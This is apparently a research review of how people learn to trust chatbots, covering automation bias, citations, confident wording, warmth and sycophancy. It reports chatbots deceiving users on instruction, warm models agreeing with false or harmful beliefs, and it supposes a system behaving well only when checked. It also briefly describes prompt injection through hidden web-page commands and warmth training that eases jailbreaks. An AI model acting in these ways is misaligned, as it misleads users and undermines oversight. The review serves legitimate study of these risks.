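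The experiment measured users' reliance on a system's accuracy and did not measure their beliefs about its safety. The simulated market also made judging a system easier than in real life, because users could discover its quality after using it. Users could not do this with a true credence good, so information from other people would matter more.

### Learning a risk from experience

People also respond differently to the same risk depending on how they learn about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between gambles for small amounts of money. Half read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per press, before choosing which to play for real.

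In the problem closest to Marta's, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if experience made people give rare events too little weight.

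Part of the reason is that the students stopped early, after a median of 15 presses for both buttons together. In a small sample, most people see a rare event less often than its true rate would suggest, as 78% did in this experiment. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who had seen fewer losses than expected chose the gamble, while only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent presses, which usually don't include a rare event, also mattered more. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

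Psychologists have disagreed about how much of this comes from the way people weigh their experience. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that unlucky samples explain the gap, so people may weigh what they have seen quite sensibly. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) responds that sampling error is only part of the explanation. The dispute makes little difference for chatbots. The rare events in the 2004 experiment had probabilities of 2.5% to 20%. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, practically every user's sample contains no failures, so even someone who weighs that sample perfectly will overestimate the system's safety if they rely on it alone.

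The students chose between sums of money, so their choices measured neither trust in accuracy nor belief in safety. But Hertwig and colleagues begin with a disagreement that looks much like the one between users and safety researchers. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination, and worries. The doctor knows the same figure but has given the vaccine for years and has hardly ever seen a seizure follow. Marta is like the doctor, except that she has never read a figure for how often the model fails. If she read a report of a model's rare failures, she might well overreact, since people who learn about risks from descriptions tend to give rare events too much weight.

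### Near misses

Marta's record is not really clean, because the chatbot once gave her the wrong weekday. Her calendar kept the mistake from doing any harm. Hospitals call this a near miss. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care in India, defines a near miss as an unplanned event that could have caused harm but was stopped only by a lucky break in the chain of events.

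Marta could take the episode as proof that her way of working is resilient, since she caught the error and nothing happened, or as a failure that did little harm because she was lucky. The first reading is fair if whatever prevented the harm will be there next time. Her calendar will still be there to catch a wrong weekday. But suppose the chatbot invents a deadline in a notice and the tenant happens to pay without questioning it. Marta would be wrong to count that notice as another one that went fine, because the chatbot failed and only the tenant's good nature prevented harm.

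If Marta counts near misses as failures and has had one in 300 conversations, the best single guess at the failure rate is about 0.3%, and the 95% ceiling rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Near misses are also probably more common than actual harm. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents, estimated that there were 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. People have since treated his estimate as a law, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio for chatbots. Marta can also learn from near misses only about mistakes in her own work.

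### When "it worked last time" becomes a policy

Organisations can make the same error on a larger scale. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (quoted in Willison, 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger borrows Diane Vaughan's argument that organisations which get away with ignoring a safety rule come to treat the lower standard as normal. The usual example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

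Rehberger argues that language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker interferes, for instance by hiding commands in a web page the model reads. Companies still let the models' output trigger actions that matter. Usually nothing bad happens, so they become less careful or stop having people check. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

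This is an argument by analogy, and the passage Willison quotes has no figures on how many companies have cut back their checks or how quickly. To measure the effect, someone would have to track how often staff review an AI agent's actions from month to month while its failure rate stays the same. Checking less after a long period without problems can also be sensible, as it is with a pocket calculator.

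The argument is most convincing where there are attackers. A calculator's past sums are a fair sample of its future ones, but a year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody tried. Cutting back on checks also makes the record look better than it is. Fewer checks mean a smaller d in the formula above, so the company sees fewer failures, which seem to justify even fewer checks. The same could happen to Marta if she stopped reading what the chatbot had sent overnight.

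### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers have the same problem as Marta on a larger scale. Their tests often contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while people send the most popular models billions of queries a day. Since 2025 researchers have developed ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size, mostly by measuring more on each question than whether the model failed.

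Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses. They then look at how the risk of the worst question rises as the set of questions grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 questions gets a harmful answer one time in 10^6, and the worst of 1,000 gets one in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 10,000 would get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Their actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extends it.

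Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the risk of the worst question among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. These forecasts are rough, but far better than a test that finds no failures and stops there. Across all the sizes they tried, about a third of their forecasts of the worst question's risk were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. They also assumed that future questions would resemble the test questions, which excludes attackers who adapt to what the model does.

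Angell and colleagues instead alter a model's internal workings so that it gives harmful answers more often, and collect those answers. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 10,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial chatbots.

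In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. They keep the prompts that produced the most extreme behaviour, search for similar prompts and repeat. If each round keeps one prompt in ten, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. So far they have applied this method to very long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not especially dangerous. They generate the prompts artificially and caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

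OpenAI's roughly 1.3 million replayed conversations resemble real use, but OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. System A's failures would be just common enough to show up. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably wouldn't appear, although it would happen about once a day in a system that handles ten million conversations a day. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for failures that rare.

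## Do people learn from repeated use when to trust a chatbot?

Marta has only her own 300 conversations to learn from, while OpenAI can replay more than a million to estimate how often a model misbehaves. What she can learn depends largely on whether she finds out which answers were wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly with factual questions. Their experiments measure reliance on a chatbot's accuracy, so they provide only indirect evidence about beliefs about safety.

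### Five conversations with an adviser

The most direct test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a set of four experiments by Cameron Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard enough that US psychology students got only about half right, no better than guessing.

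Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a text chat and could change their answer afterwards. The advisor was GPT-4.5, with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer and permission to say false things. Depending on the student's group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student, and the researchers counted how many gave in.

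The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second never saw it. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It also made the adviser's job harder by using as the fifth question the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

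| Fifth question | Adviser's record so far | Gave in, with feedback | Gave in, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student was unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Student was unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Student was right and confident | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student was right and confident | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

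The adviser's record made a large difference with feedback but no detectable difference without it. The gap between 38% and 48% without feedback could easily be chance, since each group had only about 50 students.

The 67% is less reassuring than it looks. Those students had correctly learned that their adviser was reliable, but when it then argued for a wrong answer, two thirds of them dropped a right answer they had been almost certain of. Feedback taught them how reliable the adviser had been, which helped only as long as it kept behaving the same way.

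Feedback also worked less well than it should have when students were unsure. After seeing the adviser get four questions out of four wrong, 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure to begin with. The same group rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, and these students reported little trust in the adviser but relied on it anyway.

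Students without feedback noticed some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students sided with the adviser in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But students who had resisted its false claims did not become more sceptical of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

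Even this resistance depended on what participants already knew. Across all four experiments, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones when a participant was 90% confident in the opposite answer, but only about one point more at 50%. Students who rated themselves as experts in physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead in those subjects. For Marta, this dependence on prior knowledge makes the chatbot riskier to use for insurance clauses than for letters.

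### Does trust start high?

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. This time 263 US adults, recruited online, received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

Across all the conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When they disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, they went with the AI 83% of the time and with a human 50% of the time. By the fifth conversation, people who disagreed with the AI went with its answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. The track record made little difference for human advisers, at 51% for those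 who had always been right and 45% for those who had been right half the time.

These human advisers were ordinary participants rather than experts, each assigned an answer to defend, often on a subject they knew little about. Even when they argued for the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. So the experiment shows that people follow a chatbot more than a poorly informed stranger, but not how Marta would choose between a chatbot and her solicitor.

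Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. The evidence that people lose trust is good, at least when someone shows them the errors, but the evidence that they don't gain it is weaker. In the first two experiments, students who were unsure gave in so often that there was little room for an increase. The third experiment left more room, and trust seems to have grown there. Students gave in to the always-right adviser 67% of the time if they had seen its answers confirmed, and 38% of the time if they hadn't.

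The fourth experiment included a planned test of this question. The AI's figure rose from 83% to 90%, which was not statistically significant. But the researchers point out that the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last, which inflated the starting figure. A fairer comparison, which they made afterwards, showed a rise from 74% to 90%. Reliance starts high, and confirmed successes probably increase it.

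It is also unclear how much of that starting level is trust. Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint, labelled as coming from an AI, that gave the answer. On the last question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Much of the chatbot's early success seems to come from its arguments, because the hint should have worked nearly as well if people deferred to AI simply because it was AI.

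The design leaves out much of ordinary use. Participants had five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for being right. Real chatbots also don't usually get everything wrong. If one gets 1 answer in 20 wrong, there is an 81% chance that its first four answers will all be right, and a user with perfect feedback would then see exactly what the students with the best adviser saw. By the rule of three, rarer failures would take far longer to notice. Above all, the experiments measured whether people followed answers to quiz questions, not whether they thought the system would help a criminal or misbehave when left alone.

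### Automation bias and complacency

Human-factors researchers had found similar problems with older machines. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, brought together research on complacency and automation bias, which had mostly been studied separately. People grow complacent and check less when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or to miss problems because the system didn't point them out (errors of omission).

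Marta makes an error of commission if she sends a notice with a deadline that the chatbot invented. She makes an error of omission if the chatbot summarises a lease without mentioning that the tenant can leave early, and she never looks for such a clause. Errors of omission are harder to learn from because there is no false statement for her to catch.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They explain both mainly in terms of attention. A person watching five things will look least at the one that seems to need no help, and this can happen even to someone who knows the machine is fallible.

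The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product, though no AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. Wrong suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists, but the review describes no comparison group that went without the ten correct ones, so the experiment can't show how much of that influence came from the good start.

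The clearest measurements for language models come from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The best-known puzzle asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten usually comes to mind first. Participants could consult a chatbot, and hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

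People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

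Given those two figures, surrender would still raise people's average score as long as the chatbot was right more than about 38% of the time. This may be why the habit is hard to break, since anyone who keeps a rough tally will find that consulting the chatbot helps. The average is a poor guide if one error does much more harm than a wrong answer to a puzzle.

The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would help. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. People did better overall and may have surrendered somewhat less, but the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

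Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that feedback made a large difference. Differences in design probably explain most of this apparent conflict. The worst adviser in that study was wrong every time, so students could learn from feedback what to expect next. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was sometimes right and sometimes wrong for the same person, so people could learn from feedback that it made mistakes, but not which puzzle it would get wrong next. Real chatbots are much more like Shaw and Nave's. To use one well, people need what Lee and See call specificity, and they get little of it from a tally of past successes.

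The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected less. If Marta has to find the lease, open it and read nine pages to check one sentence, she may well not check it.

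### Who checks an answer?

These experiments mostly measure automation bias. To study complacency, researchers have to observe whether people check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which web pages people opened. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time, and a button that opened a web search. Participants could also use any other source.

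Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 opened none, and 54 opened them for some questions. The researchers detected no difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. They had picked wrong answers that were also common in search results, so nothing about them looked odd. People were somewhat more likely to check ordinary websites when they thought a question was too difficult for a chatbot, but they judged difficulty poorly and often rejected right answers because they thought the question was too hard.

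General trust in chatbots did predict checking. People who trusted them more were much less likely to open other sources. Their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. One participant explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as existing before the task, but they measured it afterward. Some participants may have reported more trust because they hadn't checked and so hadn't found any errors.

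Participants were about as likely to check the sixth answer as the first, so the study shows no sign that they became complacent. But six questions are probably too few for complacency to develop, and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Many people also abandoned the survey when they learned that they had to install the extension. Those who stayed may check answers more than most people do at home, or may just mind surveillance less.

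Checking didn't guarantee a right answer either. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Those who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but not on the particular questions where they consulted AI more than usual, so they may have been better at judging answers in the first place. The questions were designed around conflicting sources, so ordinary fact-checking may work better than it did here.

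Jones and colleagues gave people feedback without their having to ask for it. Outside the laboratory, people get much of their feedback by checking a chatbot's answers, so those who trust it most and have a lasting habit of never checking will get the least evidence that their trust is misplaced.

### Four weeks with My AI

Few studies follow people for weeks. In a small one, *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 to use Snapchat's built-in chatbot, My AI, however they liked for four weeks in 2024. The participants answered open questions after one week, at the midpoint and at the end. Because the questions covered privacy and risk as well as accuracy, the study comes closer to examining beliefs about safety than the experiments do. However, the risks people mentioned were things like data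 misuse, targeted advertising and emotional dependence.

Participants' trust changed in different directions. Some found the chatbot more natural to talk to and discovered new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed errors, adverts or how little they knew about what happened to their data. Several said they would stop using it after the study because they didn't trust it. In surveys, frequent users tend to trust chatbots more, but a month of use didn't lead every participant to trust this one.

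Many participants distinguished between tasks. One was delighted to have made "a banger carbonara" from the chatbot's recipe, and a cook finds out within the hour whether a recipe works. Another would use the chatbot only for inspiration or ideas, because he had no way to verify what it told him. Both were responding sensibly to the feedback available.

Some of the participants' trust and distrust came from Snapchat. Some found it easier to start using My AI because it was inside an app they already used, so some of their apparent trust in it predated the first conversation. Others were suspicious of the chatbot's purpose because Snapchat had a reputation as a business built on advertising, and one complained that it kept sending her adverts. In Lee and See's terms, these participants judged the chatbot's purpose by its owner, which many people in the surveys seem not to do.

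The researchers recruited participants from their own networks and had no comparison group. Asking people about privacy and trust three times in a month may also have made them warier. The study is better evidence that trust can rise or fall than of how often each happens.

### What people expect to find

The My AI users also judged the same kind of answer differently depending on what they expected. Those who treated the chatbot as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who saw it as a social companion forgave imprecise replies. But these people chose their own expectations, so something else about them might explain the difference.

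Before people talked to a mental-health chatbot, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told them, at random, that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*). The chatbot was the same whatever they had heard. People who believed it cared rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated language model than with a simple one.

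A description of a chatbot only partly determines what people believe about it. Fewer than half of the people who were told that the chatbot was manipulative came to see it that way. But the conversations tended to reinforce whatever people believed, because a chatbot responds to the tone of their messages. Someone who expects a chatbot to be kind and writes to it warmly will probably get a warm reply, and may then take that reply as evidence that it is kind.

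The study measured perceived trustworthiness over a short period, so it can't show how long such an effect lasts. But it does give a reason to discount some of what people learn from experience. If Marta's friend starts using the chatbot because Marta called it safe, and then reports that it seems safe, the friend's report adds less evidence than an independent report would.

### Which tasks give feedback?

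Jones and colleagues note that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, unclear or missing. Someone who follows financial or dietary advice may wait years to see the result. Someone who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the application letter was the reason. Many historical, political and personal questions never get a definite answer.

| Task | What the user soon finds out | What can stay hidden |
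|---|---|---|
| Writing a short program | Whether it runs and gives the expected result | A security hole, or an error with unusual data |
| Cooking a carbonara | Whether it tastes good | Very little |
| Applying for a job | Whether an interview follows | Whether the letter made any difference |
| Advice about a quarrel | How the friend reacts | How other advice would have turned out |
| Interpreting a lease | Usually nothing | Whether the interpretation was right |
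| Sorting a mailbox overnight | Whatever the user reviews | Everything else the agent did |
| A stranger's request for a poison | Nothing | Whether the chatbot helped |

Feedback on whether something works may not show whether it is safe, even within a single task. A recipe for bottling beans at home can produce beans that taste fine although the jars never got hot enough to destroy the spores that cause botulism. A program can run perfectly while leaving customers' passwords exposed. In both cases the user gets quick, clear feedback on taste or function, and may take it as reassurance about safety.

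Users therefore get patchy feedback about harm in ordinary use, sometimes only when the harm occurs. A typical user gets almost no feedback about misuse, as with any credence good. Users could get feedback about what a system does when nobody is watching only by reviewing its work afterward, and few would do that every day for an agent meant to save them time.

More everyday feedback could even make one safety problem worse. If a system behaved well when users could check it and badly when they couldn't, it would build up the same record as the always-right adviser in the third experiment. Users would see its good answers confirmed and would be easier to mislead when it mattered. No one has shown that today's chatbots do this to their users, but Marta could not rule it out from her own experience.

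People who notice a system's repeated errors may also misjudge the cause. In the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. Students who had just seen it get all four questions wrong rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, even though it had been instructed to mislead them every time.

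## How do fluent, warm and agreeable answers affect trust?

Users seldom learn whether an answer was right, so they usually judge an answer by how it reads. Suppose Marta asks her chatbot whether she can keep part of a deposit because the tenant scratched the floor. It replies with four tidy, confident-sounding paragraphs, links to two websites, sympathises with her and agrees that she can keep the money. Any of these features might make her trust the answer more. Researchers have tested most of them separately, mainly for their effect on trust in a chatbot's accuracy or advice. Only the studies of agreement also measured whether the chatbot seemed honest and well-meaning, which is closer to a belief about safety.

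### Length and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person saw 40 answers, either to difficult multiple-choice exam questions or to trivia questions. The researchers compared these judgements with the model's confidence, which users normally don't see. On a multiple-choice question, the model's confidence is the probability it gives to the option it picks, such as 46% for C.

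To compare people with models, the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often the right one had received more confidence. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 60%, so the explanations conveyed little of the information about mistakes that the internal confidence contained.

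People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers had picked many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, the two models in that part of the study, got only about half the questions right. A current chatbot would do far better in ordinary use.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models how long their explanations should be and how sure to sound. People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they weren't better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and the data suggest there is no real difference.

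People also had much less confidence in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". The researchers had assigned the wording regardless of the model's actual confidence, so it was no guide to accuracy. To estimate what would happen if it were, they then looked only at the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy.

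This was a simulation on existing data. Nobody in the study used a chatbot whose expressions of doubt were consistently meaningful, so nobody could learn to take them seriously. The benefit in real use could therefore be larger, or it could be smaller if people stopped reading a phrase they saw every day.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed even less of the text. They showed 68 people answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with step-by-step reasoning, which contained a planted error half the time. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

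| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence of certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 |
| Sentence of doubt | 84% | 3.75 |
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 |

A single sentence of doubt, which added nothing about the question itself, changed acceptance by 12 percentage points. A mistake in the reasoning, such as putting Miami in California, changed it by 8. The study is too small to show that the sentence had a larger effect than the mistake, but it clearly had an effect. In the Miami example, the final answer was correct even when the reasoning was flawed. If the same was true of the other questions, people put off by the sentence of doubt were rejecting correct answers.

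The smaller effect is more encouraging because it means some people read the reasoning and noticed the error. But that error was fairly easy to notice, because most adults know roughly where Miami is. Marta would find it much harder to spot a wrong step in an explanation of deposit law.

### Citations

Links should be better evidence than a confident tone, because a reader can follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they got answers with no links, one link or five. Some people got links to relevant pages, while others got links taken at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one link raised trust about as much as five.

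Ding and colleagues conclude that links raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They estimate that having links raised trust by 0.39 points and that making the links random lowered it by 0.27. If the two effects add up, random links raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no links, which could easily be chance.

The loss of 0.27 is puzzling. The links appeared as small numerals, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over one, which they did for just 193 of 1,976 answers with links. For the other 90%, random links looked exactly like relevant ones, so people had little reason to trust those answers less. Much of the 0.27 may be a chance difference between the groups. It is safer to conclude that people trusted answers with numerals more and rarely checked where the links led.

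People gave lower ratings to the answers whose links they checked. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or begun to doubt because of what they saw. When people checked random links, they rated the answers about the same as answers with no links. But discovering that a link was random didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's next answers. Similarly, the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues resisted an adviser's false claim without becoming more sceptical of the adviser.

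*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why so few people check a chatbot's answers. The researchers watched 20 students at King's College London use Copilot, the chatbot built into Microsoft's web browser, to plan a day out and to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient. Most knew that chatbots invent things, and many said they would check anything important. Yet on factual matters, they usually accepted an answer if it included a link. One student said there was no point in opening the website when the answer already contained the information.

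Another participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged one of the links reliable because its address ended in "org.uk". The page was actually about a training course on talking to people in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The participant was confused and began to wonder about the answer, but still thought its claims were correct because they sounded logical, which is a poor test of a language model's output.

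Seymour and colleagues point out that students are used to academic citations, which are nearly always accurate and made in good faith. Their participants may therefore have trusted links more than other people would. Those who wanted to check an answer generally used a search engine, but Copilot also gets much of its material from a search engine. If Copilot has summarised a popular but mistaken page, the search may return the same page and seem to confirm the mistake.

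Links can be informative even if the user doesn't open them. Many chatbots search for relevant pages before they write, which tends to reduce errors, and a link may be a sign that the system did this. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, however, the website searched for pages only after the chatbot had written its answer. Users can't tell from a numbered link whether the search came before or after the answer.

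### Warmth

Training a chatbot to sound friendlier can make its answers less accurate, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They tested models rather than users. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on questions that have known answers.

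The warmer versions made more mistakes on every kind of question. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. Still, the average increase of 7.4 points is large for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

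The gap grew when the user seemed vulnerable or mistaken. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. In the researchers' example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a more dangerous example. Most models say it is a hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and sound fascinated by the idea.

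To check whether any further training would have done similar damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm replies were somewhat shorter, but length explained very little of the difference. When the researchers instructed models to be warm without training them, accuracy often fell too, though the drops were smaller and less consistent.

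The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only these tests would have seen little reason for concern. But *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that training for warmth also makes models easier to jailbreak. Both findings could be right, since a model might refuse plain harmful requests as often as before but comply more readily with disguised ones.

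These experiments compare warm and original versions of the same model, so they don't show that the friendlier of two commercial chatbots is the less accurate one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a possible remedy, which is that a company might train a model on examples of people who are both kind and honest, such as skilled therapists. The experiments also didn't measure whether users trusted the warm models more. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment mainly about agreement.

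### Agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post. Across 11 models, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

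The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the chatbot's hidden instructions in the preprint of the same paper. One version had to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

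The table shows how average ratings differed between people who got the agreeing version and people who got the disapproving one.

| | Imagined dilemma (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's performance | +6% | +8% |
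| Trust in the chatbot's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The "performance" score covers whether the chatbot seemed capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. The "morals" score covers whether it seemed to have qualities such as truthfulness, consideration, integrity and goodwill. The morals score is the closest measure of a belief about safety in these experiments, although it doesn't cover misuse.

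Agreement changed what people thought of themselves far more than what they thought of the chatbot. It also made them less likely to apologise or admit fault. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received support did so, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

The effect on trust is harder to interpret because the study had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as support, so they compared only supportive replies with disapproving ones. The disapproving chatbot in the live chat was harsh and condemned people's conduct even when they had done nothing wrong. Some of the gap in trust may therefore come from people disliking the disapproving chatbot. A chatbot that disagreed tactfully and only with good reason might lose less trust, or none.

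The first experiment also varied the tone. Some participants read a reply in a neutral, machine-like style, while others read the same content in the voice of a close friend. The friendly tone had no clear effect on how people rated the quality of the reply or the chatbot's capability, or on whether they would use it again. It didn't change people's views of their own behaviour, and its effect on moral trust was slight and depended on whether the reply was supportive. So the evidence that warmth makes models less accurate is stronger than the evidence that it makes people trust them more. Agreement, rather than a warm tone, seems to win people over, and warmth training made agreement more common.

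In the second experiment, the researchers labeled each reply as written by a person or an AI, though an AI had written all of them. People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but its support or criticism influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

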